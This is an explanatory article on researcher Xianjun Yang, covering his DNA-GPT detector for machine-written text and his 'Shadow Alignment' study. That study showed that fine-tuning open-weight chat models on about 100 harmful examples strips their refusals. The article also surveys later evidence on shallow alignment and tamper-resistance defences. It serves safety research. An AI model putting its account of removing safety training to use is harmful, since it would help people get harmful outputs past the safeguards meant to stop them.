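# Xianjun Yang: Career and Research on Language Model Safety and AI Text Detection

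## Who is Xianjun Yang, and how did he come to study language models?

Xianjun Yang is an AI researcher at Reflection AI, an American company that builds language models anyone can download. He became known for two papers from 2023, when he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). DNA-GPT is a method for telling machine-written text from human writing. "Shadow Alignment" showed that a small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. His entry in dblp, the main online bibliography of computer science, lists him as first author of both, and in this field the first author has usually done most of the work. On other papers he is often one of many authors. The two honours on his CV are oral presentations at the machine-learning conferences ICML in 2024 and ICLR in 2026, both for papers that other people led. He is thirteenth of 23 authors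 on the ICML paper.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write and answer questions. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its predictions. After this stage, a model may well comply with harmful requests, so developers add safety training, which teaches it to refuse them. Researchers consider this part of alignment, the wider effort to make models behave as people intend. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers.

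Only those who hold a model's weights can fine-tune it freely. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, writes that customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually send prompts through an interface and receive responses without ever possessing the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and change them, including to alter how the model responds to harmful requests. "Shadow Alignment" starts from this possibility.

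### From fluid mechanics to computer science

According to the CV on his website, Yang earned a bachelor's degree in energy and power engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing (2015 to 2019), then began a doctorate in fluid mechanics at UCSB in January 2020. He quit in September 2021, started a doctorate in computer science there the next month, and finished it in November 2024.

Yang explains in one sentence on his homepage that he gave up fluid mechanics when he learned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, was coming. He adds that he had no background in computer science. This is his own account, written after the event, but he did switch early, more than a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and many others had the same idea.

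His first work in the field was a 2021 paper on identifying the relations between words in wet-lab protocols, the written instructions for bench experiments. He changed programmes that same year, so he had probably begun to work on text before the change was official. His UC Santa Barbara student page, *Xianjun Yang*, gives his subject as information extraction and data mining from text.

He names three co-advisers. Linda Petzold, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Linda Petzold*, is a professor of both mechanical engineering and computer science, which may be how a student of fluid mechanics came to work with her. She models and simulates systems that operate on several scales at once, in biology, materials and medicine, and also works on data mining. William Yang Wang is the one whose field is language. He directs the university's natural language processing group and its Center for Responsible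 Machine Learning, according to UC Santa Barbara Quantum Foundry's *William Wang*. He and Petzold are both co-authors of DNA-GPT and "Shadow Alignment".

Stephen Wilson is a less obvious choice because he is an experimental materials scientist. His interests include superconductors and other quantum materials, which he studies with neutron and X-ray scattering, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Stephen Wilson*. He is also one of the heads of the university's Quantum Foundry, which UC Santa Barbara's *Focus On* says was created with a six-year, $25 million grant from the National Science Foundation in 2019. Wilson told I-Connect007, "We are going to capture Foundry data and harness it to facilitate discovery." The Foundry later funded Yang's early papers on materials.

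### Extracting recipes for materials

Chemists who want to make a new superconductor or battery material start from other laboratories' recipes, which are written in prose in the experimental sections of thousands of articles. In *PcMSP*, Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2022) set out to turn those recipes into data a computer can use. They focused on polycrystalline materials, which are solids made of many small, randomly oriented crystals, such as common metals and ceramics. A record of what has worked is useful for these materials because the reactions that produce them often need extreme heat or pressure and are hard to observe, so chemists rely largely on educated guesses.

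The team collected 305 open-access articles, and a materials expert selected the experimental paragraphs. Four annotators then marked which sentences described how the material was made (1,497 of 2,468 did). They labeled each relevant phrase in those sentences as one of 13 types, such as raw material, operation, device or temperature. They then linked the phrases into a graph of the recipe using eight kinds of relation, which show, for example, that a temperature is a condition of an operation or that one operation follows another. In one example, strontium peroxide and cobalt are mixed two to one, put into a gold capsule, and turned into the compound Sr2CoO4 under high pressure and heat.

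All this took about 500 hours and was hard to do consistently. After the first round, the annotators' agreement on the exact extent and label of a phrase was 56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It rose to 70 after the team tightened the rules and two lead annotators went through the documents again. Yang and his co-authors call the agreement substantially high, but this overstates the agreement on complete relations, which reached only 54.

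They then fine-tuned several versions of BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words, and scored them by F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. The best model scored 90 at spotting sentences that describe a synthesis, close to the 91 that people scored. It scored 79 at labelling the phrases, compared with 89 for people. When a model had to find the phrases and the relations together, with every boundary and label correct, the score fell to 63, partly because a mislabelled phrase also makes the relations attached to it count as wrong.

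A few months later Yang, Wilson and Petzold (2023), in *MatKB*, built a search engine on top of the dataset. They started with 9.5 million publications in physics and materials science, but had the full text of only about a million. From these they kept the 5,846 articles containing phrases that experts had suggested as signs of a recipe. A model trained on the PcMSP data then extracted 269,808 labelled mentions. A user can search for every procedure that has a given oxide as an ingredient, or that heats lithium carbonate to 1,000 °C, and get the original paragraphs. The paper's claim that this beats Google is based on sample searches, not a measured comparison. In a check on articles from the PcMSP test set, the phrase filter found 230 of 290 relevant paragraphs.

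The two papers show Yang using fine-tuning for ordinary, helpful purposes, and neither is about safety. Training on about 2,000 annotated sentences was enough for a general model to process chemistry text passably well. Yang also continued his materials science work. In January 2024 he, Wilson and Petzold released Quokka, an open-source chatbot for the field, and that July all three of his advisers joined him on a large dataset of scientific figures and text.

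By then most of his papers were about other subjects. His 2024 dissertation was titled "Toward Extendable and Reliable Use of Large Foundation Models". A foundation model is a large model that serves as the base for many uses. The title fits his doctoral papers well enough, since some adapt models to new fields and others deal with detection, safety and misuse.

### Internships and collaborators

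During the doctorate, Yang interned at Tencent AI Lab in Seattle (June to September 2022), NEC Laboratories America in New Jersey (January to June 2023), Amazon in Palo Alto (March to June 2024) and Meta's GenAI group in Seattle (June to October 2024). The bibliography lists authors and dates but not employers, so any link between a paper and an internship is inferred, and some links are better supported than others.

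Yang's time at NEC is the easiest to match to specific papers. Two researchers, Wei Cheng and Haifeng Chen, first appear as his co-authors in February 2023, the month after he started there. By the end of May the three had released a study of ChatGPT as a summariser, a method for adapting models through their prompts, and DNA-GPT. Cheng and Chen also co-wrote his later detection papers. OASum, a dataset for summarising one chosen aspect of a document, plausibly came from Tencent, because it was released three months after that internship ended and none of its co-authors except Petzold appears on his other papers. The evidence for Amazon is thin. "Many-Turn Jailbreaking", on getting a model to misbehave over a long conversation, appeared in August 2025, after Yang had left the university, but Petzold and Wang are both co-authors, so the work may date from his spring at Amazon. A February 2025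 paper on choosing training data could belong to the Meta internship or to the job that followed.

"Shadow Alignment" came from a collaboration outside these places. Yang's co-authors included Xun Zhao and Dahua Lin of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xiao Wang and Qi Zhang of Fudan University. The same four worked with him on two more papers in early 2024. One was about over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and the other was about the misuse of models without safety training. Yang lists no post at the Shanghai laboratory, so his link to it is co-authorship.

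Xuandong Zhao worked with Yang on a survey of detection methods and a paper about jailbreaking. Zhao also earned his doctorate at UCSB and later moved to Berkeley, according to MATS's *Xuandong Zhao*. Xinlu Zhang, another of Petzold's co-authors, co-wrote the first materials papers and led several on medical language models that list Yang as a later author.

The bibliography dblp mixes up his publications with those of several namesakes, who work on wheat disease, the gait of Parkinson's patients and 5G networks. Subject matter alone is not enough to separate them. A 2025 paper under his name argues that language models cannot avoid making things up, which is close to his field, but it is very probably not his, because one of its authors, Zenghui Ding, regularly collaborates with the Xianjun Yang who measures limbs and joints. A safer list is the 15 papers attached to his profile, *Xianjun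 Yang*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They include DNA-GPT and "Shadow Alignment".

### Meta and Reflection AI

In December 2024, a month after finishing his doctorate, Yang returned to Meta as a research scientist and stayed for a year. He lists his employer as Meta Superintelligence Lab and says he worked across two groups, GenAI and FAIR (Meta's long-standing basic research laboratory). He worked on alignment and mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a model produce its answers.

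He joined Reflection AI in San Francisco as a member of technical staff in February 2026, and his website still listed that job in April. With the move, his work shifted to mid-training and agentic reinforcement learning, which have more to do with making a model capable than with making it safe.

Mid-training comes between pre-training, the first enormous pass over general text, and the later stages that shape how a model behaves. Developers continue training the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data, often with extra code, mathematics or long documents, to prepare it for those later stages. In March 2026, Reflection AI advertised for engineers to build computing systems for mid-training, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data (*Member of Technical Staff*, 2026).

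In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agentic reinforcement learning applies this to agents, models that act through tools such as email, files or a browser. Each attempt is a long chain of actions (search the code, edit a file, run the tests), and the score may come only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which actions led to it. Laboratories accept this difficulty because the method keeps producing gains. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 showed long, log-linear improvement from this stage, meaning roughly that each doubling of effort brought a similar gain.

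Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in March 2024. Forlini reports that it was valued at $25 billion by April 2026. Reflection argues for open models partly on safety grounds, saying that more people can inspect an open system, find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards. "Shadow Alignment" is evidence that openness also lets people remove those safeguards.

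Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and the company markets it as a model that finishes tasks with less text and therefore at lower cost. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, notes that it falls short of the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents at a command line, by the companies' own published scores. Reflection released the weights with fine-tuning recipes and tools for measuring how a user's changes affect the model's abilities and safety guardrails, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*. Yang had been at the company for eight months by then, but that doesn't show that he worked on Beam, and Deutscher credits the company's engineers only as a group.

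## How does his method detect machine-written text, and how well has it lasted?

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the best-known tools for spotting machine-written text were trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. They included GPTZero, a commercial tool, and a classifier that OpenAI had fine-tuned on text from 34 language models. Such classifiers can fail on models and subjects unlike their examples. In *DNA-GPT*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested both tools on text from GPT-4, allowing each to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. OpenAI's classifier caught 73% of the scientific abstracts but 5% of the answers to Reddit questions. GPTZero caught 11% of the abstracts and 36% of the answers.

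The alternative was training-free detection, which tells machine text from human text without training a classifier on examples of both. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell et al., 2023) made many small random changes to a text and measured each version's probability under the suspected model. Such changes usually make a model's own text less probable, because it already consists of likely words, but they can make a person's text either more or less probable. DetectGPT is a white-box method, meaning that it uses the probabilities a model gives to words. OpenAI had stopped supplying those with GPT-3.5, so detecting ChatGPT's writing required a black-box method, which uses only the output text.

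DNA-GPT has a version for each case. Yang developed it with researchers at NEC Laboratories America, where he was an intern. He and his colleagues presented it as a poster at ICLR in 2024. DNA stands for "divergent n-gram analysis". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or word pieces, so "works best when" is a 3-gram.

### Cutting a text and regenerating the rest

The method tests whether a particular model, such as GPT-4, wrote a given text. The user cuts the text, usually halfway, into a first part $X$ and a second part $Y_0$. The user then gives GPT-4 $X$, along with the original question if known, and has it write $K$ continuations, typically ten, labeled $Y_1$ to $Y_K$. If these closely resemble $Y_0$, GPT-4 probably wrote the text.

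They should resemble it because a model chooses each word from a list of probabilities and, at ordinary settings, mostly chooses likely ones. Given the same opening several times, it keeps falling into the same phrases. A person finishing the same paragraph draws on memories and opinions that the model can't guess from the opening. Yang and his co-authors call this the likelihood-gap hypothesis. In symbols, it is

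$$A_M-A_H>\Delta .$$

Here $A_M$ is the average of $\log p(Y|X)$ over machine-written continuations, and $A_H$ is the average over human-written ones. The term $p(Y|X)$ is the probability the model gives to a continuation $Y$ after the opening $X$. The hypothesis is that $A_M$ exceeds $A_H$ by more than some positive amount $\Delta$.

From this the paper concludes that human and machine text can always be told apart. That conclusion depends entirely on the gap, which the paper assumes and then supports with measurements on 2023 models. Sadasivan and colleagues had argued earlier that year that any detector must get closer to guessing as machine text becomes statistically closer to human text. The two arguments use the same mathematics but differ on whether the gap will stay open as models improve, which no proof can settle.

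The black-box score, BScore, measures how many n-grams the continuations share with the original:

$$\text{BScore}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|Y_k|}\sum_{n=4}^{25} n\log n\;\frac{C_n(Y_k,Y_0)}{T_n(Y_0)}$$

$C_n(Y_k,Y_0)$ is the number of distinct n-grams that a continuation and the original share, and $T_n(Y_0)$ is the number of distinct n-grams in the original. Dividing by $T_n(Y_0)$ and by the continuation's length, $|Y_k|$, keeps long texts from scoring higher just because they are long. The inner sum starts at $n=4$, since people and machines often use the same shorter phrases, and stops at $n=25$, since longer matches are rare. The weight $n\log n$ makes long matches count for more.

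An invented example shows the arithmetic, using whole words and natural logarithms. Suppose the second half of a text is "the drug works best when patients start it very early", which has ten words, seven 4-grams and six 5-grams. The suspected model writes two continuations of ten words each:

- "the drug works best when doctors give it very early"
- "most patients feel better after a week of regular treatment"

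The first continuation shares the run "the drug works best when", which contains two 4-grams and one 5-gram. The 4-grams add $5.545 \times 2/(10\times 7)=0.158$ and the 5-gram adds $8.047 \times 1/(10\times 6)=0.134$, for a total of 0.293 after rounding. The second continuation shares no run of four words and scores 0. The BScore is the average of the two scores, 0.146. If the second half had been "my aunt swore by it but hated the metallic taste", both continuations would have scored 0.

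The gap between machine and human scores is similar in the paper's real examples. A GPT-3.5 abstract about moving wild animals to new habitats scored 0.396, and the human abstract with the same title scored 0.004. For a question about measuring head and neck tumours, the scores were 0.144 and 0.001. The user picks a threshold and treats any text above it as machine-written. A teacher can also look at the matching phrases, which a yes-or-no classifier doesn't show, though Yang and his co-authors warn that even strong matches can mislead.

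When the model's probabilities are available, the white-box score, WScore, compares them directly:

$$\text{WScore}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p(Y_0|X)}{p(Y_k|X)}$$

If the model wrote $Y_0$, it should assign $Y_0$ about the same probability as its new continuations, so the ratio is near 1 and its logarithm near 0. The model usually assigns a much lower probability to a $Y_0$ written by a person, which puts the score well below 0.

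### The results in 2023

The team tested three OpenAI models (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and two open-weight ones (LLaMa-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B). Models can recite text they saw in training, so the team gathered some recent human writing: Reddit answers from January 2022 to March 2023, and abstracts from Nature's website, collected and tested on the day they came out. It also used older sets of biomedical answers and news articles, and some German text.

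The figures below are for the black-box version and the classifiers on GPT-4 text. The black-box version used ten continuations, with each text cut halfway and the original prompt known. Each figure is the percentage of machine-written texts caught when 1% of human-written texts are wrongly flagged.

| Type of text | DNA-GPT | GPTZero | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit answers | 91 | 36 | 5 |
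| Scientific abstracts | 75 | 11 | 73 |
| Biomedical answers | 50 | 44 | 52 |
| News | 30 | 36 | 31 |

Yang and his co-authors say that DNA-GPT consistently beats the classifiers. That is fair for AUROC if one takes DNA-GPT's best setting each time. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). On the stricter measure in the table, DNA-GPT loses narrowly on biomedical answers and news. The gap is wider on GPT-3.5's news articles, where OpenAI's classifier caught 74% and DNA-GPT at best 63%. These percentages are rough because each set had only 150 to 200 texts, so the 1% threshold depends on one or two human texts.

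The white-box results were stronger. On text-davinci-003, WScore caught between 97% and 100% of machine texts in all four sets, while DetectGPT never caught more than 2.4%. Part of that difference may come from the set-up, since Mitchell and colleagues had reported AUROC scores of 90 to 99 for DetectGPT on other data, according to *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024). On news text from LLaMa-13B, however, the white-box version caught 20% even though it could use the model's probabilities, while the black-box version caught 47%.

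On German text, DNA-GPT and OpenAI's classifier both had AUROC scores between 90 and 94. GPTZero scored about 12, far worse than guessing, because it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than machine-written text.

The team also tested edited text, using a smaller model, T5, to replace random five-word stretches in 100 of GPT-4's Reddit answers. With about half the text revised, DNA-GPT's AUROC fell only from 99.09 to 98.48, while both classifiers got much worse once the edits passed 30%. This kind of editing leaves many of the original phrases whole, and BScore works as long as some of them remain. Rewording every sentence would probably reduce its accuracy more.

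### What the method needs to know

The simplest limit is cost. The team found that five to ten continuations were enough, but that still means paying a company like OpenAI to generate half of each document up to ten times, while a classifier processes it once. The team tested only texts of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 characters and warns that the method may fail on much shorter or longer ones. It can also fail on text the model has memorised. Given openings from Wikipedia articles, text-davinci-003 copied at least three consecutive sentences word for word in 13 of 100 cases. At the 1% threshold, DNA-GPT caught only 0.33% of GPT-4's continuations of Wikipedia openings.

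DNA-GPT can detect much less machine-written text when it doesn't have the prompt. Without the original question, detection of GPT-4's biomedical answers fell from 50% to 15%, but for Reddit answers it fell only from 91% to 84.5%. When *ExaGPT* (2025) used DNA-GPT as a baseline, it gave the method both the prompt and the temperature behind each text, which a teacher checking an essay would rarely know. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.

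The method's most serious requirement is access to the suspected model. In *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content*, a review of the field led by Yang, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2023) sort detection problems by what is known about the model: its full weights, some of its output probabilities, only its name, or nothing. They call the last case the hardest and the closest to real life, since teachers often don't know which service a student used. DNA-GPT belongs in the middle two cases. They also argue that fixed public test sets are losing their value, because developers may train both models and commercial detectors on them.

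When the source model is unknown, a user can run DNA-GPT on each likely model or use another model as a stand-in. Yang and his co-authors tried two very small stand-ins, OPT-125M and GPT2-124M, on the Reddit data. AUROC scores were between 68 and 82, compared with 97 or more when they had the right OpenAI model and the prompt.

*DALD* (2024), a NeurIPS paper Yang co-wrote, improves the stand-in by training it to match the source model's hidden probabilities more closely. An existing white-box detector is then run on the stand-in. On GPT-4's biomedical answers, this raised DNA-GPT's score from 89.5 to 98.8 and that of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker relative of DetectGPT, from 81.8 to 97.9. On GPT-4's news text, DNA-GPT rose only from 69.8 to 75.2, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 99.5. By 2024, Yang's own method was no longer consistently the best choice. The approach is also less convenient than training-free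 detection, since someone has to adapt the stand-in to each source model.

Yang also used stand-in models in an October 2023 paper he led on detecting machine-written code. The method adapts DetectGPT, which changes words at random and would often break a program. According to *ChatGPT Code Detection*, the new version makes its changes with Incoder-6B, a model built for code, so that the altered program still makes sense. Small stand-in models then estimate the probabilities that aren't available from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

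### How it has fared since

DNA-GPT has mostly done poorly in later tests, though none of them repeats the conditions of 2023. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 different settings. DNA-GPT used the same model for regeneration, so it was always checking against the model that had written the machine texts. Its AUROC, where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing, was 87 at a temperature of 0.5, 70 at 0.7, 49 at 0.9 and 1 at 1.3.

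The score of 1 matters less than it seems, because at that temperature the model writes nonsense that shares no phrases with anything. The 49 is more worrying, since text at 0.9 reads normally. Dubois and colleagues think the results were poor because their setup was too far from the one the method was meant for, which was ChatGPT with a base GPT model as the suspect. That is reasonable, and a raw model like theirs may vary its continuations more than a chatbot does. Yang and his co-authors had also seen their detection rates drop as they raised GPT-3.5's temperature from 0.7 to 1.4. Still, people who use a detector can't control the settings used to generate the text.

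A larger test used peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a set of 788,984 reviews, half by people and half by five language models, and ran 18 existing detectors on it, including DNA-GPT. They left out of the main results for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude any method that caught less than 1% of machine reviews at a 1% false-positive target. DNA-GPT is missing from those results, so it presumably fell below that threshold. They ran the detectors with a toolkit's default settings, and no single default model could have been the source of reviews from three companies' models. The test was therefore closer to the unknown-source case, which conference organisers face, than to the one DNA-GPT was designed for.

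Like DNA-GPT, the method that did best on GPT-4o and Claude regenerates the text and compares the versions. Yu and colleagues call it Anchor. It gives the submitted paper to several language models, has each write a review, and measures how close the suspect review is to theirs in meaning. DNA-GPT instead starts from half of the review and looks for matching phrases. At the 1% target, Anchor caught between 82% and 89% of the reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. So regenerating text has lasted better than counting shared n-grams, at least where the detector has access to what the writer was responding to.

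The strongest of the 18 existing detectors was Binoculars, which compares how surprising a text is to one model with how surprising another model's predictions are. *Spotting LLMs with Binoculars* (Hans et al., 2024) reported that it caught over 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging only one human text in 10,000. On the peer-review benchmark, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 98% of reviews written by Llama but only 17% of those by GPT-4o. All five models in this benchmark date from 2024.

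Researchers still cited DNA-GPT in 2026, for example in *MGTEVAL*, a platform for evaluating detectors, and *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*. These citations show that it is a known point of reference, but they are little evidence of how well it would detect text from current models.

*From Tokens to Files* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written code, notes that the whole family of training-free detectors based on probabilities assumes that machine text is more predictable than human text. That assumption is becoming less reliable. *DNA-DetectLLM* (2025), an unrelated method despite its name, cites studies in which the measurable features of human and machine writing overlap substantially. Small changes in how text is generated can also disrupt these detectors. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, a mild penalty on repeating words cut the AUROC of Binoculars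 from above 90 at many ordinary settings to 7.

Trained classifiers haven't solved the problem either. Dubois and colleagues trained one on text from all their settings, and it was at least 95% accurate on each. When they swapped the human news articles in the test for articles from a different source, accuracy fell to 72%. Yang and his co-authors found much the same failure in GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier in 2023.

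Text with mixed authorship is even harder to detect. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn a human reviewer's main points into a full review, Anchor flagged only 19% of these reviews at its 1% target. They consider this partly a good thing, because the judgments are still the reviewer's and using a model to write them up may be legitimate. Dubois and colleagues say that nobody should punish a student based on a detector's result alone.

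## What did "Shadow Alignment" find about safety training, and does it still hold?

Developers carry out safety training before they release a model's weights. In *Shadow Alignment* (October 2023), Xianjun Yang, Xiao Wang and colleagues asked whether that training survives when other people later fine-tune the model. Yang and Wang are listed as equal contributors.

### The 2023 experiment

The team fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, each model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful questions paired with compliant answers. This took about an hour on one graphics processor. Before and after fine-tuning, they asked each model 200 forbidden questions from three categories of harm that they had left out of the training examples.

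The violation rate is the share of these questions that a model answers instead of refusing. The team checked many replies by hand, because models sometimes opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. They also measured ability as the average score on six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense.

| Model | Violation rate before (%) | Violation rate after (%) | Ability before | Ability after |
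|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0 | 98.5 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0 | 99.5 | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.5 | 99 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B | 14 | 99 | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 18 | 98 | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 19 | 99.5 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 18 | 99.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 8 | 98.5 | 55.1 | 55.0 |

The larger Llama 2 model had been safety-trained on about 100,000 examples. Further training on 50 harmful examples raised its violation rate from 0 to 93%, and training on 500 raised it to 100%.

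The extra training removed the models' refusals but left their skills largely intact, with no model's average ability score falling by more than one point. This matters because a model that stopped refusing only because the training had wrecked it would give answers of little use. The result suggests that safety training had taught the models to withhold harmful answers without removing the ability to produce them. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, fell as the number of harmful training examples increased.

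The training examples were all single questions in English, but the effect carried over to longer conversations and other languages. Two annotators continued 30 conversations that had begun with an unsafe answer, and 28 were still unsafe at the second turn. That share fell slightly over the third and fourth turns. The larger Llama 2 model answered 98.5% of the test questions when they were translated into Chinese and 92.5% when translated into French.

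The figures for the original models in those languages are less reliable. The paper's text gives rates before fine-tuning of 19% for Chinese and 17.5% for French, while its table gives 19.5% and 19% for Llama and 7% and 17.5% for Baichuan. The table also lists Llama's French rate as rising 1.9 times, but the rates in the table work out to a rise of nearly five times. The conclusion holds either way because every version shows a large rise. If the table is right, Llama 2's safety training was already weaker in Chinese and French than in English, where the model had refused everything.

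### How far the result reaches

The test questions covered different categories from the training questions but came from the same source and probably shared their style, so the violation rates may be somewhat higher than they would be on questions from elsewhere. The team's other tests included ToxiGen, a separate set of prompts for measuring hateful language, on which the larger Llama 2 model's toxicity rose thirtyfold.

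A bigger gap is that a violation rate doesn't measure how much an answer would help someone do harm. The two annotators rated 76% of one model's answers extremely harmful, but they didn't judge whether the answers were correct or would work. Models of this size from 2023 had limited expert knowledge. Yang and his co-authors call the altered model "perfect for misuse", a stronger claim than their tests support.

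Yang and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a 2024 ICLR workshop on secure and trustworthy language models. The abstract for that version adds a ninth model, ChatGPT-3.5. Its weights are not public, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through a paid service, so the problem extended beyond open models.

Other groups independently found much the same thing at about the same time, which is better evidence than any single violation rate. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) reports that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Qi's group also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In October 2023, Rishabh Bhardwaj and Soujanya Poria published another paper on undoing alignment.

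### Why safety training comes off so easily

"Shadow Alignment" showed that refusals are easy to remove but did not explain why. The best-known explanation is from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. They call this shallow alignment.

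They compared safety-trained models with the versions that came before safety training. Given a harmful request $x$ and the opening of a harmful answer $y_{<k}$, each version assigns probabilities to the next token. The team measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

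This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two versions agree exactly and grows as they differ more. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, a small Google model, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the version without safety training would.

The team also ran the reverse experiment, making models with no safety training begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama 2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. The stock opening had nearly the same effect as safety training, presumably because ordinary text that starts with an apology rarely goes on to comply.

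Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's predictions most at those same early tokens. The safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to a compliant opening, so its error there is large and training corrects it first. In one run on Llama 2, six weight updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

This fits the Yang results well. If refusal depends mainly on a few opening words, a small amount of training can remove it without changing the model's other behavior. But the direct evidence comes from two families of small models, and newer safety training may affect more than the opening words. To extend refusal past those words, Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several kinds of attack harder. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the opening words can change.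 A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require this method, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't make people use it.

### Newer and larger models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest later test. It tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, and searched over many settings. It scored answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and how convincing they were. An altered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a hard general-knowledge test.

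Every model had at least one version that scored above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In early tests of larger models, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion scored 0.93. So the central finding has held for newer models, and greater size did not protect them in this range.

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the ability requirement and looked only for the most harmful-seeming version, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. An attacker can easily damage a model this way, but can usually find a version that keeps its skills by trying different settings.

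### The three remedies and how they have done

Despite their findings, Yang and his co-authors "advocate open-sourcing LLMs" and say they want to protect such models from misuse. They defend publishing the attack on the grounds that others might already be using it in secret. In one short paragraph, they suggest three remedies but don't test them: filtering harmful text out of the training data, developing sturdier safeguards (such as adversarial training), and building models that break when someone retrains them for harm.

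Filtering has the most encouraging results so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They flagged suspect documents using a list of key terms. In one version, they dropped everything flagged, about 8% of the main training set. In another, they used a trained classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the missing subject but no worse on unrelated ones.

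The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing material. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences. Teaching a model new material takes far more training than uncovering material it has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could easily run 10,000 steps. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since the harmless research dataset they used, along with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000.

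Their models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a second defence helped with that, but no combination withstood both supplied information and fine-tuning. Filtering also doesn't protect refusal, which is what "Shadow Alignment" measured. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. If so, a filtered model can still lose its refusals, but it has less dangerous information to give. Even for facts, success may depend on how the filtering is done. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

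Sturdier safeguards have attracted more research and done worse. Many of them rehearse the attack during safety training. In simplified form, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\theta'$ is the weights after a short simulated attack. The first term keeps the model safe and useful as released. The second, $R$, penalises the model if the simulated attack succeeds, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. The weakness is that a real attacker can train differently or for longer than the simulated one.

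Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, but in tests by other teams the best have lasted only several hundred steps. TAR, one of the best-known defences, cut the worst harmfulness score in TamperBench by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model, and only part of that drop came from not following the requested answer format.

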